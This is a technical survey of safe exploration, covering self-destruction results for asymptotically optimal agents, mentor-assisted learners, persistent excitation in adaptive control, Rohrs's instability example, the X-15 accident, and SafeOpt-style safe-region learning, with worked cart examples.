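Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, introduced this standard and pointed out that, oddly, an agent that walks into a "hell" it can never leave still counts as optimal, because every policy does equally badly from there. They also proved that no deterministic policy can meet the standard when a program can compute how the agent discounts the future. A random policy can, because its rate of exploration can approach zero while it still explores infinitely often. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*,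 constructed such an agent, called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Its guarantee holds only if the agent does not become ever more far-sighted.

The 2020 theorem shows that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and the real environment contains no "heaven", then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The event of most interest is the agent's own destruction.

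An event stays accessible if a recognisable situation keeps coming up in which following some fixed course of action for a set number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For the cart, the situation might be "facing an open dock" and the course of action "full speed ahead for 40 steps". The fall becomes inaccessible if such opportunities stop, perhaps because someone has built a wall or the cart's motor has failed. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when its destruction has become inaccessible.

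Under the No Heaven assumption, no sequence of actions in the real environment makes the agent's value approach 1, the value of receiving maximum reward forever. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't do so nearly all the time. The assumption is mild for a cart that will always have some late bins.

The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the cart keeps finding itself in front of the open dock, but drives at it only seven times in its whole existence.
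2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the cart drives at the dock an eighth time, and then pays the maximum reward for ever. A program for the real world with a counter added can describe this world, so the agent has to succeed there too.
3. The eighth attempt never comes, so the two worlds produce the same data and the agent behaves identically in both.
4. In the second world, the agent is always one attempt away from a value of 1, while No Heaven keeps its actual value below 1 by a margin that doesn't shrink. The gap V* − V therefore never closes, which contradicts strong optimality.
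5. The agent must therefore drive at the dock infinitely often. If each attempt destroys it with probability at least p, its chance of surviving j separate attempts is at most (1 − p)^j, which tends to zero.

With p = 10%, the chance is 35% after ten attempts and 0.5% after fifty. The full proof builds up the 40-step drive one step at a time because the value is exactly 1 only when one more step unlocks the reward. The second world serves the same purpose as the decoy in the two-route example.

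The agent is still at risk under a weaker standard that only requires V to approach V* on average over time. Under this standard, the agent can keep making serious errors at a falling rate. Cohen and colleagues prove that any event then either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning accessible in a fixed share of all steps.

### How much the theorem matters for a real machine

The theorem describes what happens over infinite time and gives no rate, so the agent might survive for a second or for longer than the age of the universe. It also applies only to an agent that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance, whereas engineers exclude many. For example, the designer of a warehouse cart would exclude a world in which the eighth fall off the dock brings unlimited reward. Once the designer removes such worlds from the set the learner has to allow for, step 2 of the proof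 fails.

Simple exploration rules also fall outside the theorem, because they are not optimal in every computable environment. Suppose a gate opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A learner that explores with probability 1/t takes an expected ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 exploratory action in total at those steps, although it explores infinitely often overall. It may therefore never find out what is behind the gate, which may keep it alive if what is there is fatal.

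An engineer may want some events to be inaccessible to a machine with a narrow job. A steel barrier along the dock makes the fall inaccessible and still lets the cart do all its work. Cohen and colleagues accept that "incapacitated" is the wrong word for a chess program that cannot destroy itself, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it became unable to destroy itself. The theorem applies to each event separately, so a barrier at the dock does not prevent accidents involving the battery or people in the aisle.

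They defend their general setting by pointing out that the real world is neither fully observable nor made up of a finite number of recurring states. If the result held only in simple settings, one might expect better technology to solve the problem, as with crashes of self-driving cars. They also criticise the usual assumption of ergodicity. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed for an ergodic world can fail catastrophically in a world with traps.

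An agent can also give up optimality and stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues work through an example with two actions. The known action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of ½ to that date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the unknown action at the first step and returning to the known one if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward is then only 1 in 103. Another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent does better never to try again. This seems sensible in a dangerous world, though the agent will miss the reward if the date does come.

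### Mentee: letting a mentor do the exploring

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. At each step it either takes the action it expects to earn the most reward or lets a mentor, such as a human operator, choose. Mentee calculates the mentor's share of the choices from how much it still has to learn, whereas DAgger can reduce the expert's share on a fixed schedule.

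Mentee keeps one set of probabilities for what the environment might be and another for how the mentor might behave. It estimates how far watching the mentor for j steps would change these probabilities, and calls the expected change the information gain, I. Each possible stretch of j steps adds the following to the probability of deferring at this step:

1/(j²(j + 1)) × min(1, η·I/j)

The constant η sets how readily the agent defers. The sum covers stretches of every length, including those that could have begun a few steps ago, so that the agent has some chance of completing a long one. The weights in front add up to 1, so the total is a valid probability.

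If the agent's horizon stays bounded, the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and if it kept deferring above some fixed rate, it would have to gain infinite information. Under the same condition, its expected reward becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. By then the agent can accurately predict what would happen under the mentor's policy, and it would change its behaviour if that policy earned more reward.

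The phrase "from the same position" leaves a familiar gap in the guarantee. If Mentee drives off the dock, the guarantee still holds, because the mentor could do no better from the bottom. Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that only the exploration is safe. The agent can still destroy itself by taking the action it estimates to be best, if it generalises badly from its observations.

A simulation tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, and reward dispensers lay at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The test favoured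 Mentee, because the agent was given in advance the possible contents of a cell and the mentor never made a fatal move. The ideal version reasons over all computable environments, which no real computer can do, so the simulation used a small set of possibilities and an approximate planner.

### When a learner can stop asking

Mentee gradually stops asking questions, but its safety is not guaranteed. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make safety the only objective. At each step, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the right action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The learner's score is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe over T steps, which is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken. The learner never sees these probabilities and learns only from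 the mentor's answers.

Another assumption, "local generalisation", is that if the learner copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the risk differs from that of what the mentor would do now by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. This lets the learner reuse the mentor's earlier answers.

Even so, they prove that in general a learner must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or, in the worst case, face nearly certain catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions, "left" or "right", is safe and the other carries a small risk. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner predict it in the next.

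Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the learner has to guess there. It guesses wrong in about half of them, making about 450,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of surviving all of them is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly have survived. If the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but slower than T, the learner's chance of survival tends to zero as T grows.

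In a warehouse, the right action in one situation is usually a guide to the right action in others. The rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres" has one unknown number, so knowing whether to brake at 2 metres helps a robot decide what to do at 1 metre. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner can ask its mentor for help less and less often when the mentor's rule belongs to a known class that is simple enough. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the rules in the class could produce every possible combination of answers. For the braking rule it is 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not the nearer one. The proof requires the VC dimension to be finite and the situations not to cluster too tightly at particular points. If an opponent can choose the situations freely, the proof requires a stricter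 measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite, and for the braking rule it is infinite.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule and lowers it when the rule's action differs from the mentor's. It usually acts on a rule drawn according to these weights, but asks for help if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the same action. It also asks at random from time to time to keep the weights accurate. The weighting limits how many mistakes it makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Under the stated conditions, the share of steps on which it asks for help and its total extra risk compared with the mentor both tend to zero as the planned run gets longer. For longer runs, the algorithm requires a situation to be closer to earlier ones before treating it as familiar.

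### Earning rewards without resets

A cart can avoid catastrophe by never moving. Plaut and colleagues (2024) left open whether a learner could both avoid catastrophe and earn a high reward in a single attempt when some actions are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can, under similar assumptions.

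They begin with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, a learner cannot tell which is which. They then compare the learner with a mentor that starts from the same place and acts independently. If the mentor reaches heaven and the learner ends up in hell, the difference in reward counts against the learner at every later step. This closes a gap in asymptotic optimality and in Mentee's guarantee, neither of which penalizes past mistakes.

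The new proof splits the learner's shortfall in reward into two parts, one for being in worse states than the mentor and one for taking worse actions in those states. If an algorithm's total extra risk of catastrophe is at most R in every problem of the earlier kind, its total shortfall over T steps is at most (T + 1)·R. If R tends to zero, so does the average shortfall per step. The proof requires local generalisation for the effects of actions too, meaning that copying an old answer in a similar state must lead to nearly the same next states as the mentor's action would.

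The bounds on the number of questions are weak for machines with many sensors. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps with a question falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), leaving out constant factors. For n = 2, that is 10% in a run of a million steps and 3% in a run of a billion, which takes about a year at 30 steps a second. For n = 10, the figures are 53% and 39%. The bound on extra risk shrinks at nearly the same slow rate, so for ten sensor readings it would usually still be too loose to be useful after a year. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

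### What the mentor has to provide

These results depend on different assumptions about the mentor. The table includes an algorithm by Kosoy (2019), described by Plaut and colleagues, that works only with a finite number of states but can outperform a mediocre mentor.

| Method | What it assumes of the mentor | What the learner achieves in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Has a fixed policy that the agent considers possible, and can be poor at the task. People must trust it not to cause the harm they fear | At least the mentor's reward from the learner's present position |
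| Kosoy's algorithm | Takes only safe actions, and has some chance of taking the best one | Close to the best possible reward |
| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | Has a fixed policy from a known, simple class, with answers that carry over to similar situations | Almost the same total risk of catastrophe as the mentor |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | The same, and the effects of its actions also carry over. It need not be optimal | Almost the mentor's average reward, or better |

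The last two guarantees only require the learner to be about as safe as its mentor, so they offer little protection if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build the application if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe. The proofs also assume that the mentor answers before the machine acts, so a cart with a human mentor would have to stop safely while it waits.

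The learner must also recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure the distance between situations perfectly, and acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major unsolved problem. A dry ramp and a wet one can look almost the same to a camera, but the braking command that stops the cart on the dry ramp sends it over the edge on the wet one. Software that measures distance by comparing images will treat the wet ramp as familiar and will not ask for help.

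## Test signals in feedback loops: how much noise learning needs, and when the loop becomes unstable

A camera may not show the difference between a wet ramp and a dry one. A feedback controller can hide such a difference even from perfect sensors, because it always answers the same situation with the same command. Take the cart that steers back to the middle of its aisle, in the notation of control engineers:

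x′ = a·x + b·u + w, with u = k·x

Here x is the distance from the middle, x′ the distance one step later, u the steering command and w a random disturbance. The number a describes what happens to an offset without steering, and b how strongly the cart responds to a command. The gain k is negative because the cart steers back. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x′ = (a + b·k)·x + w

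However long the cart runs, its records determine only the sum a + b·k. These three carts produce the same data at k = −0.62:

| a | b | a + b·k at k = −0.62 | Best k | a + b·k at k = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1.62 | 2 | 0.38 | −0.70 | −1.38 |

"Best" means the lowest average of x² + u². If an engineer raises the gain to −1.5, the first two carts stay stable, but the third swings from side to side and its offset grows by 38% at every step. If the engineer switches the steering off, the first cart returns to the middle and the third moves farther and farther away from the middle.

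Stronger natural disturbances do not help, because u still follows x exactly. A random term in the command does:

x′ = (a + b·k)·x + b·σ·n + w

The software knows each draw n, so it can estimate b from how x′ varies with n. If w has a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in b after N steps is 1/(σ√N). With σ = 0.1, reducing the error to 0.1 takes 10,000 steps, or about five and a half minutes at 30 steps a second, and halving σ would quadruple that time.

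The software can also get this information without added noise. Running the cart for a while at each of two different gains gives two sums, from which the software can solve for a and b. If an engineer has already measured b on a test stand, the ordinary disturbances are enough to find a.

Control engineers call the missing property persistent excitation. In this example, it requires a window length N and a positive number α such that, in every window of N steps,

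Σ (p·x + q·u)² ≥ α for all p and q with p² + q² = 1

If u = k·x, every term is zero when p and q are in the ratio −k to 1. The condition must hold in every window, so injecting noise only once, when the machine is new, does not satisfy it.

### Dual control

In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum coined the term "dual control" for the problem of using the same commands to steer a system and to investigate it. Dynamic programming solves this problem in principle. The controller's plan takes into account both the system's position and the information gathered so far about a and b, so it can weigh how much a test command worsens steering now against how much it improves steering later. The calculation is usually impractical because there are too many possible states of information to consider.

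A controller that accounts for its uncertainty but plans only one step ahead can get stuck. Suppose a = 1 and the estimate of b is 1 with variance v. The command that minimises the expected value of x′² is

u = −x/(1 + v)

With v = 1, the cart steers half as hard as it would if b were known exactly, and with v = 9, a tenth as hard. Weak commands provide little information about b, so v stays high and the steering stays weak, much as the greedy learner never goes back to route A.

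### Noise that shrinks as the estimates improve

A much simpler method than dual control turns out to be nearly as good as any, for one class of machines. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, study the linear-quadratic regulator, which is the linear machine with squared costs described above, with any number of state variables and commands. Their algorithm works as follows:

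1. The engineer supplies a gain that keeps the machine stable, however inefficiently. The software starts with this gain and adds Gaussian noise of variance 1.
2. The software divides time into epochs, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of an epoch, it estimates a and b by least squares from the previous epoch's data.
3. It checks whether the estimates are accurate enough for a controller based on them to stabilise the real machine. If they are not, it keeps the engineer's gain for another epoch.
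4. After the check succeeds, it calculates the best gain at the start of each epoch as if the estimates were exact. It also keeps later estimates within the range of plausible values it found at that point.
5. It adds Gaussian noise with a variance proportional to 1/√τ, where τ is the length of the epoch.

Simchowitz and Foster call this a form of epsilon-greedy exploration, but on a machine it behaves like Gaussian action noise.

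If the noise adds a loss of 1/√t units at step t, its total loss after T steps is about 2√T, or 200 units after 10,000 steps. Errors in the estimates add a second loss because they make the gain slightly wrong. This loss grows with the square of the error in b, and that square is about 1/(σ²t) after t steps. The table gives both totals after 10,000 steps, assuming that a unit of each loss counts equally.

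| Noise variance at step t | Cost of the noise | Cost of the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 10,000 | 10 | 10,010 |
| 1/t^0.25 | 1,333 | 37 | 1,369 |
| 1/√t | 199 | 199 | 397 |
| 1/t^0.75 | 37 | 1,333 | 1,369 |
| 1/t | 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 |

Simchowitz and Foster disprove other researchers' conjecture that a cleverer algorithm could reduce the total to something like the logarithm of T. Suppose the controller is operating one of two carts, whose true responses to steering are b and b + Δ, with a adjusted so that both carts look the same under the best gain for the first. To tell them apart, the controller has to depart from that gain, and its squared departures must add up to about 1/Δ². If it fails to tell them apart, it may use the wrong gain throughout, which adds about T·Δ² to the total. With T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, both amounts are around 100, which is √T. Whatever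 the algorithm does, its total reaches about that much on one of the two carts.

The theorem concerns the worst case among similar machines, so it doesn't rule out faster learning when the engineer knows b. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the full rate is √(m²·n·T) for m commands and n state variables, so the rate for a machine with 4 motors and 12 state variables is about 14 times the cart's. The constants in the upper bound also grow steeply as machines become harder to stabilise.

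Shrinking the noise over time partly avoids the conflict between exploration and survival. A machine that takes dangerous actions with probability proportional to 1/√t is practically certain to be destroyed. If instead the noise has a standard deviation that starts at σ and a variance that falls as 1/√t, the expected number of draws beyond 3σ is about 0.003 over the machine's whole life, however long, compared with one every 370 steps on average at constant variance. Small noise can still be informative because a linear machine responds in proportion to the command. However, small movements in the middle of the aisle provide no information about the edge of a loading dock.

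### When the assumptions are false

Real machines are linear only over a limited range. A joint with static friction doesn't move until the torque passes a threshold. After 10,000 steps the noise is a tenth of its original size and may no longer move the joint. The software then records commands that have no effect and may estimate that b is close to zero. At the other end of the range, a saturated motor or a sliding tyre stops responding to larger commands.

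The algorithm needs a stabilising feedback gain at the start because its first estimates take time. If an uncorrected offset grows by 5% at each step, then at 30 steps a second it grows more than fourfold every second. An error of 1 mm would reach about 2.3 km within ten seconds, though realistically the machine would collide with something within five. A machine that settles by itself can start without feedback.

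The squared cost also sets no hard limit on the cart's position. In the example with a = b = 1 and k = −0.62, suppose the shelves stand 4 units from the middle of the aisle. Without added noise, the cart's position would be past the shelves on 0.02% of steps. With the noise of variance 1 that the algorithm uses at first, this would rise to 0.9%, about 40 times as often, although the average of x² only doubles. An engineer can reduce the noise to a tenth of its amplitude to avoid the shelves, but then learning to the same accuracy takes 100 times as many steps.

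The theorem also assumes that a and b never change. Because the epochs double in length, a cart that has run for a month may not recalculate its gain for another month, even if a change in its tyres alters a or b in the meantime.

Finally, the algorithm assumes that its list of state variables is complete. If the cart carries a swaying mast that the model omits, the mast's motion distorts the software's estimates of a and b. Control engineers learned in the early 1980s that an adaptive controller can behave very badly when its model leaves something out.

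### Rohrs's example

By 1980 several groups had proved that certain adaptive controllers were stable. In the usual design, the engineer specifies a reference model, which describes how the machine should respond. The controller measures the error e between the real output and the model's output, and keeps adjusting its gains to reduce it. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested such controllers in simulation on this machine:

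output = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229) × command

Here s is the variable of the Laplace transform, which engineers use to describe how a system responds at different frequencies. The designer knows about the first factor, a slow response that takes about a second, but has left out the second, a fast and heavily damped response at about 2.4 Hz. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), so the machine should respond three times as fast as it naturally does.

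The command is u = k_r·r − K·(y + d), where r is the desired value, y the true output and d a disturbance in the measured output. The controller changes its two gains at these rates:

dK/dt = (y + d)·e and dk_r/dt = −r·e

According to the designer's model, the loop is stable for any positive feedback gain K. With the fast response included, a standard stability test puts the limit at K = 17. The simulations started at K = 0.65, with these results:

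| Desired value r | Disturbance d | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seemed to settle, then became unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Output settled for a long time, then became unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second (2.6 Hz), the controlled machine's response lags by half a cycle, so corrections reinforce the error. An engineer can avoid commanding that frequency, but white noise includes it, which is a reason to be careful with random test signals. White noise at 30 commands a second spreads its power evenly up to 15 Hz, so more than 90% of its power lies above 8 radians per second (1.3 Hz), the frequency at which the response omitted from the model already adds a lag of 55 degrees. Filtering the noise to lower frequencies keeps it where the model is accurate,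 but slower noise also moves the machine further.

The last two runs are more worrying, because an engineer can't choose the disturbances. A disturbance appears in both the measured output and the error. The controller multiplies the two, and the product of two sine waves of the same frequency usually has a nonzero average, so the gain drifts in one direction for as long as the disturbance lasts.

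When r = 0, the measured output equals the error, so K grows at a rate of e² and can never fall. With d = 3, e = 3/(1 + 2K) for slow changes. As K rises from 0.65 to 17, the error shrinks from 1.3 to 0.09, so the controller appears to be improving until it fails after about 13 minutes. With a disturbance a tenth as large, failure would take 100 times as long, about 22 hours, so an hour of testing would not reveal the problem.

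A lightly damped machine can become unstable at a lower gain. Rohrs and colleagues replaced the fast response with one at 10 radians per second that rings more, and reduced the disturbance to 0.1 sin 8t. The gain drifted more slowly but had less far to go, so the loop became unstable after about the same time. If the slow part of the machine was unchanged, the limit on K had dropped from 17 to about 4.4.

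The stability proofs were correct, but they assumed that the designer knew exactly how many stages of lag separate the command from the output. This machine has three, and the model has one. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that small unmodelled time constants are enough to violate a condition the proofs relied on. They describe the slow drift as a new kind of instability that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed gains.

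Rohrs and his co-authors concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". They made the first sine wave large so that the instability would appear within a reasonable simulation time, and they ran no tests on hardware. The first published version, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), contained simulation errors, which they corrected in 1983 after colleagues pointed them out. When Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published the work in a journal, the editor noted that it had spurred much discussion for years and added a commentary by Karl Åström.

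### Bursting: long calm, then sudden oscillation

The run with r = 2 also shows the effect of too little excitation. In steady conditions without a disturbance, the output is 2·k_r·r/(1 + 2K), which equals the desired value whenever k_r = 0.5 + K. The pair K = 0.65, k_r = 1.15 therefore gives the same steady output as K = 17, k_r = 17.5, although the second pair is at the edge of instability. While the desired value stays constant, the steady output provides no basis for choosing the safe pair, and small disturbances can push the gains along the line k_r = 0.5 + K from one pair to the other.

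This drift can cause what engineers call "bursting", in which the machine runs smoothly for a long time while its gains wander, then suddenly starts to oscillate violently. The oscillation acts as a strong test signal, so the controller can learn from it and return its gains to reasonable values. The machine then runs smoothly again, and the drift starts over.

Anderson analysed several widely used estimation algorithms in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) and found bursts followed by a decline. Espana and Praly (1993), who treat bursting as a problem in the theory of dynamics and chaos, credit him with the explanation that random disturbances cause bursting when the reference signal is not persistently exciting. *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (1997) describes a bursting scenario for a wide class of estimation methods and derives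 a lower bound on how badly they can perform when there are disturbances but too little excitation.

A long record of smooth operation is therefore weak evidence that a machine that learns in service is safe. A cart that drives the same straight aisle all week gives its controller little to learn from, and the drift in the controller's gains may not show up until the first sharp corner. Engineers can detect the drift earlier by recording the gains as well as the driving errors.

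### Dead zones, leakage and bounded gains

Rohrs and his co-authors could not cure drift by filtering out the disturbance. Filtering the output left the basic problem in place, and filtering the error only lowered the frequency at which an input destabilised the loop. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) shows a series of modifications to the algorithms after Rohrs's example. Three common modifications are easy to try on the case with r = 0 and d = 3.

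A dead zone stops the adjustment when the error is small. If the controller ignores errors below 0.5, K stops growing at 2.5, where 3/(1 + 2K) = 0.5. The designer has to know roughly how large the disturbances will be, because if d were 30 instead of 3, the error would still be 0.86 at K = 17, and the dead zone would not prevent the failure.

Leakage pulls each gain back towards a chosen value:

dK/dt = e² − c·(K − 0.65)

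With c = 0.1 per second, the drift and the pull balance at K = 2.8. But the pull never stops, so if the correct gain is far from the chosen value, a controller with little excitation slowly loses what it has learned.

The third remedy is to limit the gain directly, for example to K ≤ 10. This is safe on the first machine, where the stability limit is 17, but not on the machine with the lightly damped response, where the limit is about 4.4. Choosing a safe bound therefore depends on how well the engineer knows what the model omits. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a smoother version of such a bound to derive robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear machines whose sensors measure every state variable.

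None of these remedies identifies the right gains, so the controller still needs excitation to find them. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) reports that persistent excitation strongly affects what happens when disturbances and unmodelled dynamics occur together. A practical design might combine a small test signal, at frequencies where the model is good, with a firm bound on the gains.

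### What the X-15 accident shows about adaptive gain

On 15 November 1967 the rocket plane X-15-3 broke up during its descent, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. It was the only one of the three X-15s with an adaptive controller, the MH-96. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with such a system.

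The MH-96 adjusted its gain without adding a random test signal. It monitored its own output in a band of frequencies where instability was likely to appear, raising the gain when it detected little oscillation there and lowering it when it detected too much. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that this kept the gain as high as possible throughout the flight. Pilots generally rated the aircraft's handling at least as good as that of the two X-15s with fixed gains. But Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025) write in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* that the system worked "at the cusp of dynamic instability", and it often produced oscillations in flight.

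Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the start of the accident to electrical arcing in an experiment that nobody had tested for flight conditions, not to the adaptive gain. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The pilot had no reliable control during that time, and ground controllers kept telling him that he was doing well. The aircraft drifted sideways and went into a spin at about Mach 5.

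The MH-96 controller contributed at the end of the accident. Seven seconds after the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive, the controller began to drive the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum speed of 26 degrees a second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. The controller had a known tendency to oscillate at or near its maximum gain.

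Dydek and his co-authors reproduced much of the sequence in simulation by assuming that one control surface lost 80% of its effect. This was a guess at what the electrical fault had done, and the simulated aircraft, unlike the real one, never recovered from its spin. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same fault. They claimed that the new controller would have made all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safe, but one assumed failure in a simulation is far too little evidence for that.

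Adams could have prevented the final oscillation by switching off the adaptive system. He was supposed to do so when he took direct control with his left hand, but Barshi and colleagues believe he forgot while under an extremely high workload.

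## Exploring only where a model predicts safety

The X-15's adaptive controller had to reach the edge of instability to find it. A learner with a model of the machine can explore more cautiously, by predicting the worst that could happen before each trial and trying only what the model predicts is safe. It then uses the result to widen the range of actions it can try next. Several groups have proved that learners of this kind stay within a limit throughout training, but the guarantee depends on how each group defines the limit.

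### Average limits, probable limits and absolute limits

Most recent work uses the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost to the usual states, actions and rewards, such as 1 for each collision, and looks for the policy with

the highest expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the budget. The budget applies only to the average. Suppose a warehouse cart may have one collision an hour. It meets this limit by running a policy that causes ten collisions an hour for a tenth of the time and a policy that causes none for the rest, because 0.1 × 10 = 1. An average limit can also hide rare disasters. With a budget of 15 per episode, a policy may cause a crash that costs 1,500 in one episode out of a hundred, provided that the other 99 cost nothing.

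A different kind of guarantee is that the machine stays within the limit with probability 1 − δ. The engineer needs to know whether δ applies to each episode or to all of them together. If each episode has a 1% risk of failure, the chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a failure is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Keeping the risk over all 1,000 episodes at 1% requires a risk of only about 0.001% per episode.

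The strictest guarantee is that the machine never breaks the limit. This is possible only if every disturbance has a known maximum, which normally distributed disturbances do not have.

Two of the papers below combine these ideas by proving that, with high probability, the *expected* cost stays within the budget in every episode. In those proofs, δ mainly covers the chance that the model is wrong. Even if the model is right, a single episode can go far over the budget. The policy with the rare crash would meet this guarantee in each of 75 episodes and still have a 53% chance of crashing at least once.

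### SafeOpt: widening a range that is known to be safe

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the standard example of learning inside a region that grows. It works as follows:

1. The engineer supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. The software fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This is a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting, including those that nobody has tried.
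3. It combines the margins with an assumption about how quickly the danger can change from one setting to the next, and works out which settings are safe even in the worst case.
4. It tries one of these settings, usually one that is still uncertain, and returns to step 2.

The model's margin of error is small near a measurement and grows with distance from it. Suppose the model predicts how far a cart tilts in a corner, starts with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and treats speeds about 0.5 m/s apart as closely related. After one precise measurement at 1 m/s, the standard deviation falls to 1.0 degree at 1.1 m/s but only to 4.9 degrees at 2 m/s.

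In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) write the test in step 3 in a form that is easy to calculate by hand. Leaving out an allowance for noise, a new setting x is acceptable if some setting z already in the safe region satisfies

u(z) + L·|x − z| ≤ limit

where u(z) is the highest plausible danger at z, and L is the most that the danger can rise per unit of distance.

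Suppose the cart must not tilt more than 10 degrees. Its true tilt is 4v² degrees at a speed of v m/s, but the software doesn't have this formula. It assumes that each extra metre per second adds at most 20 degrees of tilt, and that its measurements are accurate to half a degree. It starts at 1 m/s and always tries the fastest speed that passes the test.

| Trial | Speed tried, m/s | True tilt | Highest plausible tilt | Fastest speed now allowed, m/s |
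|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.0° | 4.5° | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 6.5° | 7.0° | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 8.1° | 8.6° | 1.49 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 8.9° | 9.4° | 1.52 |

After the first trial, for example, 5.5 degrees remain below the limit, which allows a step of 5.5/20 = 0.275 m/s. The steps get shorter as the cart approaches the limit, and the speed settles at 1.54 m/s without the cart ever tilting too far. The real limit is 1.58 m/s, and the gap comes from the half-degree measurement error. Because every speed in the allowed range is safe, the learner could even choose at random within it. Choosing at random between 0 and 2.5 m/s would exceed the tilt limit in 37% of trials.

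### Being able to get back

SafeOpt suits separate trials, such as taking one corner at one speed. A machine that keeps moving can reach a place that is safe in itself but has no safe way out. Moldovan and Abbeel proposed in 2012 that a learner should explore only where it can return to its starting point with a chosen probability. This rule makes the learner avoid places that would violate the convergence proofs' assumption that the environment is ergodic.

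The return requirement is harder to check when movements are partly random. Shinde and colleagues consider a robot that knows the probabilities of its own movements but not which places are dangerous. On a map with a finite number of cells, the robot may head for a new cell only if:

- the highest plausible danger there is below the limit;
- it has a way back that cannot take it through an unacceptable cell, even if it slips;
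- no slip on the way there can take it into a cell that fails either test.

Suppose a cart is next to an icy patch. From cell B, the command "back" returns it to safe ground with probability 0.7 and lets it slide into cell C with probability 0.3. In C, every command has a small chance of sending the cart off the loading dock. The software first rules out C, because no command there is certain to keep the cart on the floor, and then B, because the only way back from B can end in C. A planner that used only the most likely result of each command would have accepted B. If C had a command that always kept the cart on the floor and sometimes moved it back to B, both cells would be acceptable. The cart might then need several attempts, but it would return to safe ground with probability 1.

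This calculation needs a list of cells. For continuous positions, Shinde and colleagues drop the return requirement because tracking the exact shape of the safe region becomes too difficult. Their robot still checks how dangerous a place is before entering it, but it can get stuck. They demonstrate the approach on a real robot arm that handles unfamiliar objects.

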